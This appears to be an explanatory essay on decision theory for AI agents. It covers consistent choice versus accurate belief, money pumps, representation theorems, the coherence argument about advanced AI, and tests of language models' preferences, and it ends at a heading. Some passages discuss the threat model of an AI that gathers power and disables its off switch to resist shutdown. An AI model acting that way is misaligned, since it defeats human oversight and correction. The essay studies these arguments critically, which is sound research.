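# Consistent Choices and Accurate Beliefs in Evaluating AI Agents

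## Two properties of an agent: consistent choices and accurate beliefs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on them, such as a person, a firm, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The theory explains a choice by what the agent believes and what it values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, because it covers how an agent's beliefs and desires fit together but not whether the beliefs are reasonable or the desires appropriate.

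An agent can therefore meet the theory's demands and still be badly wrong about its situation. Choice consistency means that an agent's choices fit together according to stated rules, whatever the agent believes or wants. Belief accuracy means that its probabilities are close to the truth. A traveller who plans every connection sensibly can still miss the train if the timetable is last year's. Having the right timetable doesn't prevent a traveller from missing both of two possible trains by switching back and forth between the routes.

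### The basic terms

One rule of consistent choice is that an agent's preferences be complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can rank every pair of dishes on a menu has complete preferences over that menu. A donor's preferences are incomplete if the donor cannot compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers don't consider such incompleteness irrational.

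Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defense of the rule is the money pump. Suppose someone violates the rule by preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Starting with water, she trades it for coffee, trades the coffee for tea, and then pays a penny to swap the tea for water. She now has water again but has lost a penny. However, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) reviewed 107 articles on the subject in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* and found no demonstration of a person being continually exploited in this way.

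Dominance forbids choosing an option that is worse than another in some possible state of the world and better in none. Suppose a walk without an umbrella is pleasant if it stays dry and miserable if it rains, while a second walk is miserable in any weather. The second walk is worse if it stays dry and no better if it rains, so nobody should choose it, whatever the forecast.

Most choices require a forecast. Subjective probability is the agent's degree of confidence that something is so, such as the 30 percent chance a mountaineer gives to a storm after studying the sky and the weather records. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's probability for it. For example, an option with a one in four chance of 20 points, and otherwise nothing, has an expected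 utility of 5. Under the standard theory, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. By representation theorems, an agent whose choices obey certain axioms can be described as if it were doing this.

Calibration is a property of the probabilities alone. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she says 70 percent, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is only part of belief accuracy. If it rains on 30 percent of days in a town, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

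### Three meanings of coherence

Much of the confusion between the two properties comes from the word "coherence". Arkes and colleagues count it as incoherence to violate either transitivity, a rule about preferences, or Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change probabilities. In looser usage, a "coherent" view of a situation is one that gets the situation right. It helps to use three separate terms: choice consistency for choices that fit together, belief coherence for probabilities that together obey the laws of probability, and belief accuracy for probabilities close to the truth.

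*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) illustrates the difference between belief coherence and calibration with a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to the same claim lacking support. Exactly one of these must be true, so the probabilities should sum to 1. Averages over many separate questions may never reveal the error, because calibration compares each answer with outcomes and not with the answer to the opposite question. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on pairs of a statement and its negation. When they read the probability off the first word of its answer, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs, and the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to state its probabilities, the average difference was 0.122. An elicited probability, the number a model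 states when asked, can evidently differ from other numbers extracted from the same model.

Incoherent probabilities can also lead to bad choices. An agent that assigns 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to it not being supported will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is supported, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is not. It spends $1.30 and collects $1.00 either way. Declining both tickets would have been better in every state of the world, so buying both violates dominance.

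Coherent beliefs have no such link to the truth. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who puts 99 percent on HIV not being the cause of AIDS and 1 percent on its being the cause. These beliefs are fully coherent, but a similar conviction in the South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed a treatment program, leading to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who puts 99.9 percent on HIV being the cause and 1 percent on its not being the cause breaks the laws of probability, since the numbers sum to 100.9, but is far closer to the evidence and would have approved the treatment.

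### A command on a machine that may be real

Suppose an AI agent can finish its task by running one command. The command does no damage on a test machine and serious damage on a real one, and the agent gives probability p to the machine's being real. Finishing the task is worth 10, harming a real system costs 100, and stopping is worth 0. The expected utility of running the command is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (10 − 100) = 10 − 100p.

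This is positive when p is below 0.1, so the agent should run the command below that threshold and stop above it. At p = 0.05, running the command is worth 5, so the agent runs it. At p = 0.5, running it is worth −40, so the agent stops. These choices are consistent, even though they differ, because the same values produce both.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of this rule. The lowest confidence at which acting makes sense is the loss from wrongly acting, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly holding back. Here, running the command on a real machine is 90 worse than stopping, and stopping on a test machine is 10 worse than running it. The agent therefore needs a confidence of at least 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9, that the machine is a test. This is the same threshold as before, stated for a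 test machine instead of a real one.

An inconsistent agent would do the reverse, running the command at p = 0.5 and stopping at p = 0.05. If finishing is still worth 10, the first choice makes sense only if the loss from harm is less than 20, and the second only if it is more than 200, so no single value for harm can account for both.

Now suppose harm reduces the payoff by only 5. Running the command is then worth 10 on a test machine and 5 on a real one, while stopping is worth 0. Running the command dominates stopping, so the agent runs it whatever it believes about the machine, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

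The example also shows that a single choice reveals little about an agent's beliefs and values. An agent with p = 0.05 that counts the harm as a loss of 100 values running the command at 10 − 5 = 5. An agent with p = 0.5 that counts the harm as a loss of 10 also values it at 10 − 5 = 5. Changing the reward for finishing does not separate them, since both agents subtract the same 5 from any reward. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, finds the same difficulty statistically. Beliefs and utilities affect choices only through expected utility, so realistic amounts of choice data barely distinguish them. The difference still matters to anyone investigating an accident, because the first agent cared a great deal about the harm but took the machine for a test copy, while the second thought the machine was as likely real as not and cared little about the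 harm.

A side bet could help tell the two agents apart. If we offer each agent a ticket that costs 0.2 and pays 1 if the machine is real, the first should decline and the second should accept. This test works only if the prize is worth as much to the agent on a real machine as on a test one, which the standard theory has to assume as an axiom.

### Four combinations

Suppose that half of the machines are real, with no visible sign of which, and that harm again reduces the payoff by 100. An accurate agent has p = 0.5. The table compares four agents. The inconsistent ones run the command when the instructions describe the payoffs as gains and stop when the instructions describe the same payoffs as losses. Each wording appears half the time.

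| Choices | Belief | Probability given to "real" | Behavior | Average result per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Accurate | 0.5 | Stops every time | 0 |
| Consistent | Inaccurate | 0.05 | Runs the command every time | −40 |
| Inconsistent | Accurate | 0.5 | Runs or stops with the wording | −20 |
| Inconsistent | Inaccurate | 0.05 | Runs or stops with the wording | −20 |

The agent that reasons correctly from a false belief does worst of the four. It expects to gain 5 on each machine but loses 40, and because it is consistent, it makes this mistake every time. The two inconsistent agents do equally badly, even though one has more accurate beliefs, because neither acts on its beliefs. So how much an agent's beliefs affect its actions is separate from how accurate those beliefs are. Some false beliefs do no harm. An agent with p = 0.3 is wrong about these machines but still stops,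 because its error does not move p across the threshold of 0.1.

Real language models do make inconsistent choices. Yamin and colleagues gave six small models short descriptions of cases from 20 datasets in medicine, finance, education and other fields. They first asked for a probability based on the evidence alone, then presented a decision with stated costs and asked for both the probability again and an action. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. The probabilities also shifted once costs were stated, by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would produce, although the evidence had not changed. Recording only whether each decision was right or wrong would not have shown whether an error came from a shifted probability or from a decision that ignored the probability.

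Larger models are more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each case, some calling for a probability and some for a decision. They estimated a single number, the inferred belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models and much less accurate for weaker ones. Weaker models were also more likely to make decisions that didn't match their stated probabilities, such as calling an event 60 percent likely but refusing a bet on it that wins two units for every one staked, even though the expected gain is 0.8 units per unit staked.

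An agent's actions can come to fit its beliefs better without those beliefs becoming more certain. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared agents before and after reasoning. In all three comparisons, the gap between the action an agent took and the action its inferred belief would favor was smaller after reasoning, in one case falling from 0.467 to 0.268. The inferred beliefs also became more spread out over the possible states, so the better fit did not come from agents becoming more certain about the state of the world. A more spread-out belief may be more or less accurate, depending on whether the earlier confidence was justified.

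### Violations that come from misread payoffs

Dominance does not depend on the agent's probabilities for the states, which makes it look like the easiest rule to test. But it does depend on the payoffs, and the tester's payoffs may differ from the agent's.

Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, showed this with people and a card that anyone could exchange for $2. They used a standard method for measuring what an object is worth to its owner. The owner names a selling price, and then an offer is drawn at random. If the offer is at least the named price, she sells the card and receives the offer; otherwise she keeps the card. Her best strategy is to name $2, whatever the offer turns out to be. If she named $3, she would turn down an offer of $2.50, and if she named $1, she might have to sell for $1.50. Yet the measured values differed from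 $2, in patterns that other economists had taken as evidence of unusual preferences. Cason and Plott traced these patterns to subjects who had misunderstood the rules. For instance, someone who thinks she will receive the price she names has good reason to name more than $2. A later paper, *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, reproduced the original results but found that this misunderstanding could not explain the errors, so at least some subjects must have been confused in other ways.

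The same thing can happen with the command. A tester sets the penalty for harm at 5, sees the agent stop, and records a dominance violation. But the agent may have believed that damage to a real system would be far worse than 5, or that the tester would reward caution. In either case, stopping was the better choice given the payoffs as the agent understood them, and the tester has mistaken a false belief about the test for an inconsistent choice.

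This excuse can be taken too far. Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-author of two of the studies above, points out in an essay that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behavior. If a misreading can always explain a choice, no choice counts as inconsistent and the concept is empty. Evaluators can test for a misreading separately by asking the agent to state the payoffs before it chooses, or by changing the payoffs and checking whether its choices follow. If an agent correctly reports payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 and still stops, a misreading is a much less plausible explanation.

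### Two ways to grade decisions

Helzner distinguishes two ways of assessing a decision maker. An evaluator can compare its choices with an answer key, which records what an informed judge would have chosen in each case, or compare the choices with each other to check whether they respond to probabilities and stakes as a stated standard requires. The two assessments can disagree. A fully consistent agent may still get answers wrong if its beliefs or values differ from those behind the key, and matching the key on one question doesn't prevent an agent from contradicting itself on the next.

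Answer keys are often hard to obtain. For a study of insurance claims, Helzner had no record of the correct choices, and building one would have meant paying experts whose judgments vary. Using outcomes as the key avoids the need for experts but introduces luck. If one machine in twenty is real, an agent with p = 0.05 decides well when it runs the command, yet one time in twenty it will do serious harm. Helzner allows that outcomes can measure decision quality under strong assumptions, such as proper incentives and enough information to learn the objective probabilities. Even a perfect key does not reveal why an agent chose wrongly, since the cause may be a false belief, different values, or a failure to act on its beliefs or values.

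Grading consistency requires no answer key, so it cannot detect a false belief. Yamin and colleagues later trained their small models to repeat the probability they had given on the evidence alone and to take the action it implied. The models became much more consistent. But the researchers never trained them on the cases' actual outcomes, and they note that their measures establish coherence, not accuracy. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses in two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile at any dropout risk above about 9 percent. A model that puts the risk at 2 percent, repeats that figure when shown the costs, and withholds support would get full marks for consistency.

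## The argument that capable AI will maximise expected utility

An agent that makes inconsistent choices can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Some AI risk researchers therefore expect sufficiently capable AI systems to stop making such choices, and so to behave as if they maximised expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, one of the argument's main statements, opens by asking why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics, and proposes that agents incur losses when they depart from expected utility maximisation.

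The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, reconstructed it in 2023. According to the argument, theorems show that an agent that doesn't behave like a maximiser of expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are series of choices that another available series dominates. Its other premise is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue such strategies, and its conclusion is that they will therefore behave like maximisers of expected utility. People who accept this usually go on to predict that such agents will pursue goals, gather power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down.

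### A money pump with numbers

Suppose an AI agent buys computing time for a company and can hold one of three contracts, A, B or C. It will pay $2 to move from A to B, $3 to move from B to C, and $1 to move from C back to A. A broker who knows this sells it all three moves, leaving it with contract A again and $6 less. A hundred rounds would cost it $600. Keeping A from the start would have been better whatever happened.

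No set of values for the contracts could produce these choices. If u(A) is the value of contract A in dollars, the three payments require

u(B) − u(A) ≥ 2, u(C) − u(B) ≥ 3, u(A) − u(C) ≥ 1.

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 6, which is a contradiction. An agent that values the contracts at $10, $12 and $15 would also make the first two payments, but it would demand at least $5 to go back to A, so it could never lose money over a full round.

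The loss from this pump does not depend on any probability, but that does not show that the whole argument works whatever the agent believes. An agent can escape the pump just by having preferences that do not run in a circle, which is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Writers on AI risk have turned to representation theorems to argue for the stronger condition.

### What the two main theorems prove

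The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for a finite number of outcomes. The agent's preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough and worse than B when it is low enough. The fourth axiom, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers. If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature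 scales.

For example, we can set the utility of a delivery today at 1 and of no delivery at 0. If an agent is indifferent between a certain delivery tomorrow and an 80 percent chance of one today, then delivery tomorrow has a utility of 0.8. This also determines other choices. A 50 percent chance of delivery tomorrow has an expected utility of 0.4, so the agent must prefer a 45 percent chance of delivery today, which has an expected utility of 0.45.

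This theorem takes the probabilities as given. If a supplier advertises an 80 percent chance of delivery today and the true chance is 20 percent, an agent can believe the advertisement without violating any of the axioms.

Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Suppose a market trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays $70 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $30 if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either weather, her probability of rain is 0.3, since 0.3 × 70 and 0.7 × 30 are both 21.

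But perhaps a dollar is worth three times as much to her on a wet day, when she sells little. Then her probability of rain is 1/8, since 1/8 × 3 × 70 and 7/8 × 30 are both 26.25. The two descriptions predict the same choice between any two such tickets, because only the product of probability and utility in each state affects her choices. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that the utility of a prize does not depend on the state, and her choices among tickets cannot confirm that assumption.

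Choices reveal even less when preferences are incomplete. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from a related set of axioms and derives a set of state-dependent expected utilities instead of a single probability and utility. At least one member of the set must be an ordinary pair of probabilities and utilities, but ensuring that all of them are requires a stronger axiom.

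Even where the probabilities are unique, they may not be accurate. Savage's derivation uses only the trader's preferences, so it would assign her a 0.3 probability of rain even in a town where it rains one day in fifty.

### Where accurate beliefs enter

A third result, the complete class theorem, comes closest to supporting the argument because it is about dominance. For an agent with complete and transitive preferences, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are above zero for every state. Any such probabilities suffice. The table shows how little this requires of an agent choosing a crop.

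| Crop | Yield in a wet year | Yield in a dry year | Best choice if the probability of a wet year is | Average yield if one year in 100 is wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | Above 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Barley | 6 | 6 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 6 |
| Sorghum | 0 | 10 | Below 0.4 | 9.9 |

None of the crops dominates another. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wet year plants rice every time, expects a yield of 9 and gets 0.1 on average. It maximises expected utility given its own probabilities, and it does not pursue a dominated strategy.

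At this step, the argument assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs, but neither premise establishes this. The premises describe an agent that does not lose by its own standards. The feared outcome, an AI that gathers power and defeats attempts to stop it, requires an agent that achieves its goals, and to do that it must be roughly right about which actions lead to which results. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a friendly goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

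An agent with false beliefs also remains easy to exploit. As Bales points out, fraudsters succeed by supplying false information, and investors succeed by understanding the market better than others. The rice planter would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in a wet year. The ticket is worth one cent on average, so a seller who knows the climate can gain up to 89 cents per ticket on average. The planter might win, so the loss isn't guaranteed as it is in a money pump, and consistency doesn't protect against it.

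Whether the predicted behavior occurs at all can also depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent may disable its off switch if it thinks the switch works, but an agent with the same utilities has no reason to do so if it thinks the switch is already disconnected. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that predicting what an expected utility maximiser will do requires constraining its probabilities as well as its utilities, for instance by arguing that advanced AI will be fairly well calibrated.

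### Any behavior maximises some utility

Another objection applies even to an agent with perfect beliefs. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that maximising expected utility rules out no behaviour. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the agent does after every possible history and 0 to doing anything else. The agent then maximises its expected utility. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, although it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

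The same device can justify an agent's choices in a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. If the agent's utilities depend on the time as well as the item it holds, each payment makes sense and the preferences are not circular.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses what matters. Consistency can make some behavior more likely without making any behavior impossible. And whether an agent is consistent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, which an outside observer can't settle by inventing a utility function that fits. Grace imagines an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings.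 The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the bot wants a good membership and a low price, but weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it likes this particular sequence.

Such a reason can take effect through the bot correcting itself, its makers correcting it, or more consistent competitors displacing it. Grace expects the result to be a less conflicted version of the same agent, and usually a more goal-directed one, because inconsistent agents waste effort, like two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places. The strength of this pressure is unknown, though it has evidently not been enough to make humans consistent.

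Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who shares Shah's doubts, replied that this defense relies on preferences inside the agent without explaining what they are. Grace suggests that a preference might be something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes, but this again describes behavior. Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points, a concept that is exact within the game but no help to someone designing an artificial liver.

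Ngo is right that nobody has a general definition, but an evaluator can still learn about a particular agent by varying its situation. The evaluator could offer the bot a choice between the $5 membership and the $6 evening membership. If it picks the $5 one, a preference for paying more becomes a poor explanation of its earlier behaviour.

Shah agreed that an agent with some goals may come to pursue them more consistently. He disputed the idea that intelligence alone gives an agent goals, which none of the theorems supports.

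*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers another way to exclude the twitching robot. It defines a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as a long one that models the whole world, so the robot is not goal-directed. A chess program is goal-directed, because we predict it best by asking which move would help it win.

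The author adds that the full formalism may be unnecessary, and that something like preferences plus "some sort of reasonably accurate model of the world" is probably enough. This wrongly makes accurate beliefs part of the definition of a goal. Anyone who knows about the error in the pizza drone's map can predict the drone very well by treating it as an agent trying to deliver a pizza. The predictor has to know what the drone believes, but the belief can be false. Shah objected for a different reason, that the definition is too broad. Many people can best predict their laptop by treating it as if it had goals, and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

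### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects that none of the theorems establishes the argument's claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems take completeness as an axiom and do not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Shah replied in the comments that every theorem has assumptions, and that a summary in plain English can't list them all. He offered a small theorem that if an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then its preferences are not circular. Shah conceded that having a price for every swap already assumes completeness, and Thornley answered that avoiding circular preferences is not the same as maximising expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing on whether earlier writers had made a serious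 mistake.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a counterexample to a general version of the claim that undominated strategies maximise expected utility. A player can refuse to play, which gives a middling outcome, or name a whole number. Naming the one hidden number gives the worst outcome, and naming any other gives the best. Refusing is undominated, because any number the player could name might be the hidden one and so turn out worse than refusing. Yet refusing never maximises expected utility. Suppose winning is worth 1, refusing 0, and losing −1,000,000. Naming a number that has probability q of being the hidden one has an expected utility of 1 − 1,000,001q, which is positive if q is small enough. There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities sum to 1, so some number has a small enough q. One reader objected that a player who declines every good bet because it could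 lose is surely doing something wrong. That may be so, but the player is not choosing a dominated strategy.

The axiom in dispute is completeness, and a money pump seems to support it. Suppose an AI agent running a charity cannot rank teaching people to read against helping people reach the age of sixty. It plans to teach 102 people to read. Someone offers it a plan that will help 50 people reach sixty instead, and it accepts, since it prefers neither. It then accepts a plan that will teach 100 people to read, for the same reason. Two fewer people will now learn to read than under its original plan, with no benefit in return. An agent that was indifferent between the first two plans would have refused the second swap, because if teaching 102 people is exactly as good as helping 50 reach sixty, teaching 100 is worse.

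The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a pump of this kind to defend completeness. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), he then relies on completeness to defend the other three axioms. Thornley replies that the agent can follow a simple rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up 102 readers, the agent refuses 100 and keeps the plan for 50 people to reach sixty. The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, because it did not prefer 100 readers to that plan.

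Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may choose any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. Its preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen proved that such an agent, reasoning backward from its final choice, will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proof covers losses the agent can foresee, but the agent can still lose a great deal if it is wrong about which offers are coming or how likely they are.

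Another worry is that the rule makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have chosen the water. A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent still completes its preferences, only at the very beginning. Petersen proves that when the agent did not foresee its options, some gaps in its preferences always remain, however many choices it faces.

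The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build agents that allow people to shut them down. An agent that picks a plan arbitrarily at the start and then sticks to it might not stay as neutral about shutdown as his proposal requires.

Uncertainty raises a separate difficulty. Let a fair coin decide the result of two plans for the same charity:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
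|---|---|---|
| Left | 102 people learn to read | 51 people reach sixty |
| Right | 50 people reach sixty | 100 people learn to read |

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that in cases like this the agent must choose the left plan, even though it cannot compare the two results whichever way the coin lands. The left plan offers the same chances of better outcomes, with a half chance of 102 readers instead of 100 and a half chance of 51 people reaching sixty instead of 50. This principle is a rule of consistency, but which plan it favors depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent thinks heads has a probability of 0.9, the left plan mostly produces readers and the right plan mostly helps people reach sixty, so the chances no longer match and the principle does not favor either plan.

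Continuity is also hard to defend with a money pump, and Bales finds only a weaker argument for it. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10 percent, 0.01 percent or smaller. That may look foolish, but the penny buys a lower risk, so the agent is not guaranteed a loss.

Petersen's result shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, but not that advanced AI will have such preferences. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds as a prediction of how AI will behave, but does not argue the point in detail.

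### The cost of becoming consistent

The argument's other premise is that advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. The usual reason given is competition, since developers work hard to make their systems capable and keep the ones that perform best. Bales replies that organisations can succeed despite having exploitable preferences. On a company board, Alice might rank three proposals Z, X, Y from best to worst, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards decide by majority vote anyway, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit such preferences in practice.

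An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. Becoming consistent also takes effort that could go into making the system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms. Consistency has another drawback for an AI that designs its own successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor must drop one of these preferences. A successor that ranks A above C would pay to get A instead of C, and its designer, which prefers C, would see this as paying for a worse outcome.

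AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions that must hold before the risk of loss makes an agent more consistent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the realistic risk must be large enough to deserve attention, and the agent must be able to change its preferences. It must also respond to the risk by wanting to be consistent, when it could instead decide that losing the money was fine because each trade was good.

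Training might make an agent consistent without the agent noticing any inconsistency. Levine observes that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward, giving training an explicit objective, although the trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own goal. However, selecting agents by their results favours accurate beliefs as well as consistency. In the dry climate, a developer who keeps whichever agent has the better harvests would prefer one that switches between rice and sorghum on a whim, with an average yield of 5, to the consistent rice planter. Success in competition is therefore not evidence of consistency in particular.

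### What survives

These objections do not rule out a weaker prediction. Bales concludes that developers' efforts will push advanced AI toward consistency, mostly in situations that it often encounters and where someone might exploit it. Since AI systems will deal with people, they may come to look consistent in most of those exchanges while remaining inconsistent elsewhere.

Arguing that a consistent agent is dangerous requires a separate claim about the agent's preferences. Bales gives the example of an agent that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. More resources and a longer existence would nearly always help such an agent, so it has a reason to seek both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with tools such as theorem provers, which work on one problem and stop when they find an answer or run out of time. Whatever these tools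 maximise, if anything, gives them no reason to keep running.

Even the chess agent will gather resources only if it believes they will help it win, and it will win more often only if that belief is true. Money pumps give it no reason to hold that belief, whether or not it is true. If advanced AI has accurate beliefs, something else will have to explain why, such as training that rewards success in the real world.

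## Testing whether language models have transitive preferences

If the money pump argument is right, AI systems will choose more consistently as they become more capable. Researchers can test this on language models by giving the same model thousands of choices, each in a fresh conversation, and checking whether its answers are consistent with each other.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known test of this kind and found the predicted trend. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models using short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 percent, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options,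 so the result for each pair is the proportion of answers that favored one outcome over the other.

### From answers to utilities

To turn these proportions into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of each outcome as varying from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a variance of σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

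P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t. Suppose a language model values a horse at 1 and a kayak at 0 on average, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the horse about 84 percent of the time. If the averages were only 0.1 apart, it would choose the horse about 54 percent of the time.

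The fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that best reproduce a model's answers. If the model's preferences were often circular, so that it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of averages could reproduce them well. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The researchers also drew sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that each model's preferences among them were circular. Coin flips would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are circular. For the largest models, the probability was below 1 percent.

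Larger models also gave more one-sided answers, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of more complete preferences. But the format cannot establish completeness, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no way to show that it can't compare the two options. If it splits its answers evenly, it looks indifferent. An evaluator could distinguish indifference from inability to compare by slightly improving one option. An indifferent agent would then have to prefer the improved option, but an agent that can't compare the two might not.

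When two outcomes were close, some models chose the same letter regardless of which outcome it stood for. Averaging a model's choices over both orders of presentation turns this habit into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the habit is how a model expresses indifference when the format forces it to choose. They support this by showing that the fitted utilities predicted choices much better after the averaging.

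### Where beliefs enter

Most of these questions do not test beliefs, because they state the outcome. A model can prefer a fall in global poverty to a kayak without knowing how likely such a fall is or what would cause it. The appeal of some other outcomes, such as the United States introducing a carbon tax, depends on what the model believes about their effects. A model might rate the tax highly because it expects large cuts in emissions, or because it cares a lot about small ones. Its choices do not show which reason applies, and its preferences can be transitive even if its forecast is wrong.

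Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. They compared the utility that a model's choices implied for each lottery with the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the prizes. The gap shrank as models got larger. Since the question supplies the probabilities, this tests whether a model uses them consistently, but not whether it can estimate them.

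Other lotteries did not state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap shrank with scale here too, so larger models seem to take account of probabilities they aren't given. But those probabilities need not be accurate. Suppose only two Democrats could win, and a model assigns a utility of 8 to a win by the first and 2 to a win by the second. If it treats the two as equally likely to win, it should assign a utility of 5 to a Democratic win. If it wrongly treats the second as certain to be the nominee, it should assign a utility of 2, which is just as consistent.

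The test of means and ends comes closer to testing beliefs about how the world works. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states, and set the probability of moving from each start to each end. Suppose working hard gives a 70 percent chance of promotion and coasting a 20 percent chance. If a model values promotion at 10 and no promotion at 0, and cares about effort only as a means to promotion, it should value working hard at 7 and coasting at 2. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

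This suggests that the models' ratings reflect some correct beliefs about cause and effect. However, these beliefs are common, and a model could also rate hard work highly because people generally speak well of it. The test did not require models to find any means the researchers had not described, or to carry one out.

### How random answers complicate the test

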